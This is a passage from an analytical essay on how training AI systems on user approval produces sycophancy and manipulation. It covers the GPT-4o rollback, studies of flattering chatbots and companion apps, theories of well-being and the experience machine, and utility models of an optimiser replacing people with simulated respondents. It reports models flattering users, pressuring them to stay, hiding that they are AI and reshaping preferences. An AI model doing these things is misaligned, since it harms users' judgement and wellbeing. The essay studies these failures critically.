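The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the model also learned to say goodbye as a substitute for a good conversation. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts repeatedly said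 goodbye.

This is better evidence about cause than most reports from real products, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. It also goes against the common assumption that a chatbot trained on approval will try to keep people talking. Farewells happened to get more hearts, and what a model learns depends on which reaction its developers count.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

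OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes combined in the update, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

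OpenAI's review didn't stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

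The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. OpenAI had used the same kind of rating as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well in the trial. The testers noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard.

This episode is weaker evidence about the effect of ratings alone than Meta's experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, OpenAI says user feedback likely contributed, and the failure is the kind one would expect from the experiments with simulated users.

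### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery is in AI models, then tested whether it influences people. They gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel. The forum had decided that all of these posters were wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

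Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were two to three times as large in an experiment where 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict.

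People also preferred the flattering answers, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments. In the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot for similar questions. In another experiment, some participants were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

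These experiments are good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement, but less clear evidence that it makes it worse. None of them had a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. In the imagined conflicts, other people had already decided who was wrong, but the live chats had no such verdict. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in those chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not what they went on to do.

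Data from everyday use suggest that users also give good ratings to conversations with more serious problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than normal.

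Some users later regretted following the chatbot's advice. One group had sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". Most users who came to believe in conspiracies with the chatbot's encouragement kept believing in them. A developer who gave users time to reconsider before counting their ratings would therefore catch some of the harm from badly judged messages, but little of the harm from false beliefs.

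Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the main problem is timing. A rating arrives at once, while regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear and is hard to trace to one answer, so training relies on the rating. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which people readily took a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it. They propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and judged on long-term well-being, which lets users choose how much the chatbot challenges them.

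### Companion chatbots

The evidence on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, is more mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. But nearly two-thirds of the users had dropped out, which the analysis could only partly correct for. The study also didn't randomly assign people to use the chatbots, so people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to them more.

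A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what seems to be the same trial, with 183 participants, and reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial ended.

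Both results can be true. Three weeks of short daily sessions is very different from a year of voluntary use, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should follow changes in users over long periods instead of only testing what a model writes.

Some companion products try to keep people from leaving, which is the opposite of what Meta's model learned from heart reactions. The same 2026 review describes an audit of six major apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with appeals to guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure. These messages made people stay longer. The audit doesn't show whether the apps learned this from users' behaviour or their designers intended it.

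### Newer models do better

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far such behaviour has changed in recent models. With advice from psychologists and safety specialists, they wrote a code of conduct under which chatbots shouldn't, among other things, flatter users without being asked, claim to have a human life, offer to replace human company, or use tricks to prolong a conversation. They tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, either real messages to ChatGPT or rewritten versions of them, and checked the replies for 3,147 possible violations.

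xAI's Grok-3 had the worst result, violating the code in 67.3% of checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the best, at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 19.2%. Anthropic's Opus models improved only slightly during 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

Rates in ordinary conversation would be much lower than these, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already caused older models to break the code. A violation also doesn't prove harm, since some people will disagree with parts of the code, such as the rule against expressing emotion.

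The best new models came out after the opening messages were public, so their developers could have trained on those messages. To check for this, Huang and colleagues also used 229 longer conversations they had kept private. Violations were more common there, but Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still did best, which suggests the improvement is real. However, when a user seemed to take the chatbot for a real person, even these two models failed to say they were AI in more than half of the checks.

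General ability doesn't explain the improvement, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are more capable than Grok-4.7 but broke the code more often. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal when they try, but it won't disappear through general progress alone. The scores don't show whether the successful companies rely less on users' ratings or have added other rewards to counteract them.

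### When the system can change what people want

A system trained on human approval may also change what people approve of, as Hibbard recognised in 2012. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. In its model, the person has a changeable state of mind, which the system's actions can affect, and each state has its own reward function, whereas the usual model scores everything that happens with a single fixed reward function.

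Their simplest example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, then showing him *n* conspiracy theories in a row is worth

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

which is positive from the third one onwards. A system that maximises Bob's approval over three or more steps will therefore convert him, and his later approval will be sincere.

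The natural response is to choose more carefully which version of Bob does the scoring, but the verdict depends entirely on that choice.

| Who does the scoring | Value of showing Bob three conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Using Bob's original preferences looks safest here. But if he had already been a believer when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him a believer, even if he later changed his mind. Serving original preferences can also make people miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated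 it.

Making the system plan less far ahead is not enough either. That would protect Bob, since converting him benefits the system only after three steps, but it would not protect someone the system feeds clickbait, which gets a good reaction immediately and loses the person's trust later. Planning further ahead would help that person but put Bob at risk.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the system. Each either allows influence that people might well object to or makes the system too cautious to be much use. The most cautious goal allows an action only if the person would prefer the result to having no system, whichever state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. The same rule could stop a system from helping someone enjoy exercise, because that case might have the same numbers as Bob's and differ only in the story. The mathematics can't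 determine which changes are improvements, because that depends on which of a person's preferences ought to count.

This also complicates one of Everitt and colleagues' remedies for feedback tampering, in which an agent treats praise as evidence about a fixed set of people's wishes. The remedy works if people have such a set, but if ordinary conversation can change what they want, the designers have to decide which wishes to hold fixed.

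There is still little experimental evidence of chatbots learning to change people's preferences to make them easier to please. Williams and colleagues' models mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had, in conversations of one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce much more harm. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve.

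### From pleasing people to replacing them

People can approve of things that don't benefit them, and training on approval exploits this. Meta's experiment demonstrates it with real users, although the farewells it produced were fairly harmless. The experiments with simulated users suggest that the same process can produce much worse behaviour, and that this behaviour can be directed mainly at the few people who reward it.

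A system that prefers substitutes to people would be a much larger step, and none of these studies gave a system that choice. Companion chatbots may take the place of a user's friends, but the approval that counts is still the user's. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, all the users were simulated, but the researchers had chosen them, and the model couldn't create more or swap a demanding user for an easier one.

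## Is a person kept happy by drugs or simulation badly off?

Calling a drugged person a substitute for a flourishing one assumes that she lacks something the flourishing person has. If happiness is all that matters in a life, and the drug really makes her happy, she lacks nothing. An AI that drugged everybody might then have done what its designers should have wanted. So the worry about fake happiness depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is an old question in philosophy.

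### Three theories and three cases

Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a person's well-being is the balance of her pleasure over her pain. According to desire theories, she is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. On an objective-list theory, some things are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them. These typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and most versions add pleasure.

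On a desire theory, what a person wants has to happen, and believing that it has happened isn't enough. If a man wants his wife to love him and she only pretends to, his life lacks something he wanted, even if he never finds out. A hedonist would say that the pretence doesn't make him worse off unless it affects how he feels.

Three invented people show where the theories disagree. Ann takes a drug that keeps her contented all day. Ben lives in a simulation that he can't tell from reality, where his friends and career are part of the program. Carla wanted to write novels until somebody edited her desires. Now she only wants to watch the tide come in, which she does every day.

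| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (drug) | Well off, if her contentment is pleasant and lasts | Badly off if she still wants other things, well off if the drug has removed those desires | Has pleasure but little else |
| Ben (simulation) | As well off as anyone with the same experiences outside | Badly off, since he wants real friends and a real career | Has pleasure, but no real friends and a false picture of his life |
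| Carla (edited desires) | Well off only as far as she enjoys the tide | Well off, on the simplest version | Badly off, since she achieves little and may have no friends |

Whether Ben is badly off in a simulation depends on the details. If he shares it with other real people, his friendships with them are genuine, and if he proves a theorem there, he has really proved it.

Carla's case is the hardest for desire theories. Suppose she has ten equally strong desires, six satisfied and four frustrated, for a net score of 2. An editor who deletes the four frustrated desires raises her score to 6. Helping her achieve them would raise it to 10, but so would replacing them with four desires that always come true, such as a wish for the sun to rise. Under the simplest desire theory, these last two changes are equally good for her.

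Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available. If well-being were the sum of a person's satisfied desires, becoming addicted would improve the user's life, and hardly anyone would accept that. Some desire theorists therefore count only what a person wants for her life as a whole, or what she would want if she were fully informed. These theorists can condemn Carla's editor if they consult Carla as she was before the editing. But they have to decide whether to consult the earlier or the later Carla, and Carroll and colleagues found no general answer to that question in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

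Objective lists avoid this difficulty, but they can lead outsiders to underrate lives they wouldn't want. Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), describe a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than an eye. Of those who answered, 72% said they were happy, and this group's average rating was +3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Unlike Ann, these people still have relationships and understand their situation. But anyone who calls a contented person badly off should be able to explain what she is missing.

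The theories seldom conflict this sharply in ordinary life. Berridge and Kringelbach report that people who feel a lot of pleasure also tend to find their lives meaningful, so a measure of one is a fair estimate of the other. Sedation would break that correlation, just as strong optimisation of a proxy often breaks its correlation with the intended goal.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. A user could believe she was making friends or writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes in her brain. If pleasure were all that mattered to people, they would have no reason to refuse a machine that offered more of it, but Nozick thought they had three. People want to do things, not just experience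 doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is an "indeterminate blob". The machine would also limit them to a reality no deeper than what humans can build.

When the philosopher Dan Weijers (2014) asked participants whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, 84% said no. But some refused for reasons unrelated to hedonism, such as a fear that the machine would break down. People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in, which psychologists call status quo bias.

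The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested reversing the story to control for this bias. In his version, you wake up in a white room, learn that your life so far has been a program you chose forty years ago, and are asked whether you want to go back to it. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates a similar question, and varied what he told them about their real lives.

Later researchers changed other parts of the story. Weijers asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, so neither option was the status quo. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2017) replaced the machine with a pill, which people find less alarming. They also offered a pill that improves a person's abilities instead of her experiences. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a future in which everyone is plugged into a machine that provides pure pleasure without a simulated world.

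| Study | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine? | 84% refused |
| Weijers | Which life should the stranger have? | Close to an even split |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, knowing nothing about your real life? | 54% would leave |
| De Brigard | Leave, if you are really in a maximum-security prison? | 13% would leave |
| De Brigard | Leave, if you are really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco? | 50% would leave |
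| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine? | 29% would |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves your experiences? | 53% would |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that improves your abilities? | 89% would |
| Inglis | Is universal pure pleasure a good future? | 5.3% agreed |

De Brigard's results are hard to explain if people care about reality above all, because nearly half of those who knew nothing about their real lives would have stayed in the machine. The results don't support hedonism either, since status quo bias can explain both why people stay and why they refuse to enter. Also, only about 24 students heard each story, so a figure of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

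Inglis's question comes closest to describing an AI that sedates everyone, and it got the clearest answer. Nobody in that story has to leave a familiar life for a strange one while others carry on as before, but the change is still enormous, so status quo bias could have lowered the figure. De Brigard's prison story implies that people's willingness to live in a simulation depends on what awaits them outside, so an AI that needed their consent could get it by making the real world worse.

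Another problem with all these studies is that choosing a life isn't the same as judging how good it would be for oneself. A mother might refuse the machine because her children need her, even though she believes she would be better off inside it. The philosopher Eden Lin therefore prefers to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one lived in the machine and the other in the real world. Worries about the machine breaking or children being neglected don't affect this comparison. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, so anyone who thinks the real-world life is even slightly better for the person living it has rejected hedonism.

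Hedonists can answer that people have good practical reasons to value reality. Illusions usually collapse and hurt those who believed in them, so a habit of preferring the truth leads to more pleasure over a lifetime. On this view, the habit misleads people when an illusion never collapses. This explains how most people could come to dislike the experience machine even if hedonism were true. But it isn't an argument for hedonism, and a similar story about useful habits could explain away almost any value, including the value people place on pleasure.

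### Bliss without the lever

The philosopher David Pearce thinks the usual examples make hedonism look worse than it is. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he complains that any plan to abolish suffering with biotechnology reminds people of either soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile, or a rat that presses a lever until it dies. Pearce wants neither, and hopes genetic engineering will one day give people "gradients" of lifelong well-being, so that a bad day would still feel worse than a good one but both would feel better than anything people feel now.

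The gradients matter because bad feelings carry information. Someone who feels equally blissful whether her hand is on a hot stove or in cool water will get burned. A person with Pearce's gradients could still notice problems, make plans and care about friends. Pearce adds that even crude stimulants tend to make animals explore more, and that "feeling blissful isn't the same as being 'blissed-out'". Such a life could score well on all three theories, unlike Ann's.

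Pearce's future is therefore a poor defence of what an optimiser would probably do, since an AI that scores only contentment has no reason to preserve curiosity, friendship or a working sense of danger. The AI would create that future only if its goal included the things that distinguish it from wireheading.

Yudkowsky defends the opposite view in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He values the joy of a scientific discovery, but he also wants the discovery to be real, and a pill could supply only the joy. In deciding which future to aim for, he considers both how people feel and whether they reached their happiness by their own efforts.

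In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, makes a related case against the view that a superintelligence would be safe if it maximised pleasure. His version of Nozick's machine gives the user the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, and its makers launch her into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. Muehlhauser finds that most people decline the offer.

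Some of his readers disagreed. One would have taken a machine as convincing as the one in *The Matrix*. Another disliked the idea of being alone, even if he would never feel alone, but said he would probably still choose the machine over his present life. A third put almost no weight on what people say they would do, and predicted that the streets would be deserted if the machine ever went on sale.

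Muehlhauser agrees that intuitions can mislead, so he adds evidence from neuroscience that people and animals want things other than pleasure. In one experiment he cites, rats that were short of salt for the first time wanted intensely salty food, although they had never enjoyed it. This refutes the idea that every desire is a desire for pleasure, but it doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of well-being, which says that only pleasure is good for people. A hedonist can accept that people often want things that do them no good. The neuroscience raises a different problem for anyone who hopes to make people happy with electrodes.

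### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue it. The two usually occur together. Researchers can observe liking in animals that can't talk, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall the experiments that changed their minds. Rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never chose to eat or drink. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, these rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for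 food without showing any more enjoyment of it.

The same separation appears in people. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of the drug too small to feel, or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often and insisted afterwards that they had been trying the two equally. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, also describes patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors. At least 15% of them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities any more than before.

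Liking also seems harder to produce than wanting. According to Berridge, liking depends on a few small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, that have to act together, while wanting depends on a larger and more robust system. This bears on the argument from effort, that stimulating people is much easier than giving them what they value. If craving is easier to produce than pleasure, the easiest intervention may leave people craving something they don't enjoy.

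The chemistry is more complicated than this summary, because opioids seem to affect both wanting and liking in humans. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports a randomised trial in which a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced people's wanting of rewards, while a drug that blocks dopamine had no robust effect. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, found that blocking opioid receptors reduced the pleasure people got from erotic pictures. The cocaine users' behaviour still shows that people can work for something without enjoying it, whichever chemicals are responsible.

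Even to a hedonist, it matters a great deal which proxy an AI maximises. Counting how often users come back to a product, or how often a subject presses a lever, measures wanting rather than pleasure. An AI that maximised such a count could fill the world with people like Parfit's addict. A hedonist would call this a failure, because these people would feel little or no pleasure.

### What patients with electrodes reported

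Doctors have put electrodes into the reward systems of individual patients, though nobody has wireheaded a human population. The most famous patient is known only as B-19, a young man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath was trying to cure of depression and of his attraction to men. When given a button to stimulate himself, B-19 pressed it about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth".

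In *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that B-19 felt much pleasure. Heath never quoted him as saying that the stimulation felt nice. It aroused him sexually but never led to orgasm, and it made him want more sex and more stimulation. Their reading is plausible, but a missing quotation is weak evidence against the report of the doctor who was there. The abstract of Heath's own earlier paper on two other patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

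*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At worst, she used it all day, neglected her family and stopped washing, and she developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

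The patient probably felt some pleasure from the stimulation, but it hardly seems enough to explain what she gave up or her attempts to stop. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* emphasises the anxiety and extreme thirst that came with the stimulation, and finds no evidence of distinct pleasure. That conclusion is too strong, because a longer passage from the case report, reproduced in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), calls the erotic sensation a "pleasurable response".

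Stimulation through other electrodes clearly does feel good. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who both reported euphoria when researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One laughed that he "could do this all day". Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a patient whose neurologist turned up the voltage step by step. At 5 volts he felt "fantastic" but found it a bit too much, and his anxiety rose sharply. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked for a higher setting to be a little happier, and the neurologist refused.

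So whether a sedated or stimulated population would be well off by the hedonist's standard depends on the method, and we couldn't tell just by watching how eagerly people used it. Asking them is better, but their answers raise another problem. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a Dutch case in which an electrode suddenly made a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder very happy while her compulsions continued. She asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave the settings alone. He told her his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

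Schermer argues that making someone feel good isn't the same as improving her well-being, and thinks it unlikely, though possible, that this patient was better off. If the happiness would have lasted, a hedonist would disagree, and would see the psychiatrist's refusal as a question about doctors' duties. But Schermer also doubts that a request is fully the patient's own when the stimulation may have prompted it, and this doubt doesn't depend on any theory of well-being. It would also apply if an AI drugged its users and then asked whether they approved, because the drug may have prompted their approval.

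### Manufactured people and programs that feel nothing

Ann, Ben and Carla are humans who can feel, but a simulated respondent may not be able to. Whether it can feel matters more than anything else about it. To a hedonist, a galaxy full of programs that give five stars but feel nothing is worth as much as an empty one. If the programs do feel pleasure, a hedonist counts every one of them.

In the earlier budget example, flourishing people gave a total score of 80,000 and simulated respondents gave 50,000,000. Suppose these scores accurately measure pleasure for any being that can feel it, and let *p* be the probability that the simulations can. Their expected total is then 50,000,000*p*, which exceeds 80,000 whenever *p* is above 0.16%. Someone who wanted to maximize expected pleasure would therefore replace humanity with the simulations even if there were only a very small chance that they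 feel anything.

Hedonism alone doesn't require an AI to replace existing people with new happy beings. It is a view about what is good for each individual, and a further principle is needed to conclude that the new beings make up for the loss of the existing ones. A hedonist can still think that people have a duty to those who already exist. The people the AI got rid of would lose all their future pleasure, and creating strangers wouldn't compensate them. A hedonist who accepts this duty has a strong objection to replacing people, but a much weaker one to giving them pleasant drugs.

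Desire theorists have a harder time deciding which programs count. If a desire is just a tendency to bring something about, a program built to give top ratings might have one, and would satisfy it millions of times a day. Most would require more, perhaps a mind that understands what it wants or one to which things can matter. But a manufactured being that met this higher standard would raise Carla's problem in its purest form, because its makers could give it easily satisfied desires from the start, without overriding the wishes of an earlier self.

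On an objective-list theory, a good life takes more than pleasant feelings. Beings that only felt pleased and gave ratings would have no friendships and would achieve and understand very little. Manufactured beings with real projects and real friends could have excellent lives, and it would be odd to call them fake people. Designers who wanted the present human population to flourish would still have failed. An optimiser trying to get ratings with few resources also has little reason to make beings of this kind.

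People can't reliably tell from conversation whether a program feels anything. Berridge predicted in 2018 that programs would soon talk about enjoying sunsets so convincingly that listeners would credit them with emotions, but pointed out that this wouldn't prove they had any. The Center for AI Safety's work on euphorics also leaves open whether they do. A mistake in either direction could be terrible. People might hand over the future to programs that seem happy but feel nothing, or mistake contented programs for mere software and later delete billions of them to make room for something else.

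## Would a preference for substitutes override everything else the system wants?

An AI that likes substitutes might still spend most of its effort on other things. Many people love sweets or computer games and still raise children and go to work. The dominance claim implies that in a capable optimiser, the preference for substitutes would override everything else it wants. Much of the support for the claim comes from an older idea about minds whose values are nearly right.

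### A future that lacks only novelty

Value fragility is the thesis that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values produces a nearly worthless world. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

The essay's best-known example is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend but has done neither, becoming its own experience machine. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind was possible.

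A capable mind might not get bored. Boredom makes people explore, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that a steady trickle of novelty isn't the most efficient way to explore, and that people now want novelty for its own sake. A mind that has a million days to fill and knows of 1,000 kinds of day could try each kind once, which would take 0.1% of its time, and then repeat the best one 999,000 times.

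The thesis also depends on how human values combine. Suppose a future gets full marks for nine of ten things that people value and zero for novelty. Its worth falls by only a tenth if we average the marks, but falls to zero if we multiply them. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of certain values would leave a future with no worth ("a single blow and all value shatters"), though losing others would not. His own example is a good day repeated endlessly, which still seems better than no life at all, so "worthless" may be too strong.

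Yudkowsky and Soares use the novelty example again in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, but they don't expect that outcome. They argue that engineers who could give an AI every good value except novelty would almost surely be able to keep it from acting until they had finished. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he and Soares didn't press the old thesis very hard in the book because current technology is too crude for such a near miss. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but are most fully satisfied by something very different from what the designers hoped for.

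Even if value fragility is true, the dominance claim doesn't follow. The novelty example is about a missing value, whereas an AI with a taste for substitutes has an additional value and may also have ordinary human ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies is also about things the proxy leaves out, and doesn't cover things the AI values a little.

### A small share for real people

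In the earlier budget example, an AI with 1,000,000 units of resources bought nothing but simulated respondents, because the ten-millionth added as much to its score as the first. Suppose its returns diminish instead, and its utility is

w ln(P) + (1 − w) ln(S),

where P is the number of flourishing people, S is the number of simulated respondents and w is the weight it gives to real people. With a logarithm, every doubling is worth the same, so going from 100 people to 200 counts as much as going from a million to two million.

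If the AI spends x of its budget B on people who cost a each, and the rest on simulations that cost c each, its utility is

w ln(x/a) + (1 − w) ln((B − x)/c).

The prices only subtract the fixed amounts w ln(a) and (1 − w) ln(c), so they don't affect the best choice of x. At that choice, moving a small amount in either direction gains nothing, so w/x = (1 − w)/(B − x), which gives x = wB.

The AI devotes the share w of its resources to real people, however few resources each substitute needs. If w is 1%, the AI uses 10,000 units on 100 flourishing people and the other 990,000 on 9.9 million simulations. If each simulation needs only a thousandth as much, the AI makes a thousand times as many and still supports the same 100 people.

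This result depends on the logarithm. The table below applies other kinds of diminishing returns to the same budget, which could support 10,000 people if all of it were spent on them. As before, a person takes 100 units and a simulation takes 0.1.

| Utility from n of each kind | Real people if both kinds have equal weight | Real people if they have 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| n (no diminishing returns) | 0 | 0 |
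| √n | 10 | 0 |
| ln(n) | 5,000 | 100 |
| −1/n | About 9,700 | About 7,600 |

If value grows with the square root of the number of simulations or people, the AI still puts almost all its resources into simulations, because each one takes so few. If value follows −1/n, where n is that number, extra simulations soon add almost nothing, and the AI puts most of its resources into people. Nobody knows which curve, if any, describes the preferences of a trained AI.

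The logarithm also rules out extinction by assumption, because ln(0) is minus infinity. If the AI uses ln(1 + P) and ln(1 + S) instead, it keeps nobody when w is below about 0.01%. With ten times the resources, this threshold falls to about 0.001%, so a richer AI can care less about people and still keep a few of them.

A preference for substitutes doesn't have to override everything else the system wants. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the assumption behind this, that the AI values flourishing people, correctly understood, and merely gives them a low weight. They argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that giving an AI some humanlike values is very different from giving it all of them at low weight.

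Diminishing returns protect the size of the share the AI spends on humans, but they don't determine what it buys with that share. If the AI values contented humans instead of flourishing ones, it will spend its 10,000-unit budget on 500 sedated people at 20 units each rather than on 100 flourishing people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's preferences would stay separate the way the two terms in the formula do. Many humans want to preserve nature, but even conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly change people to suit its other preferences.

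Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a more hopeful case, in which an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and their best guess is that an AI wouldn't develop this preference at all.

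The examples are good evidence that an AI could care about people a little and still treat them terribly, but they don't show how likely this is. An AI that learned human concepts from human writing would probably not confuse people with nematodes. But "contented" and "flourishing" are much closer in meaning, and confusing those two would be enough for it to treat people terribly.

Designers may not have to get every value right separately. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have a single goal that refers to humans and whatever they are trying to do. They think giving an AI such a goal is far beyond current training methods.

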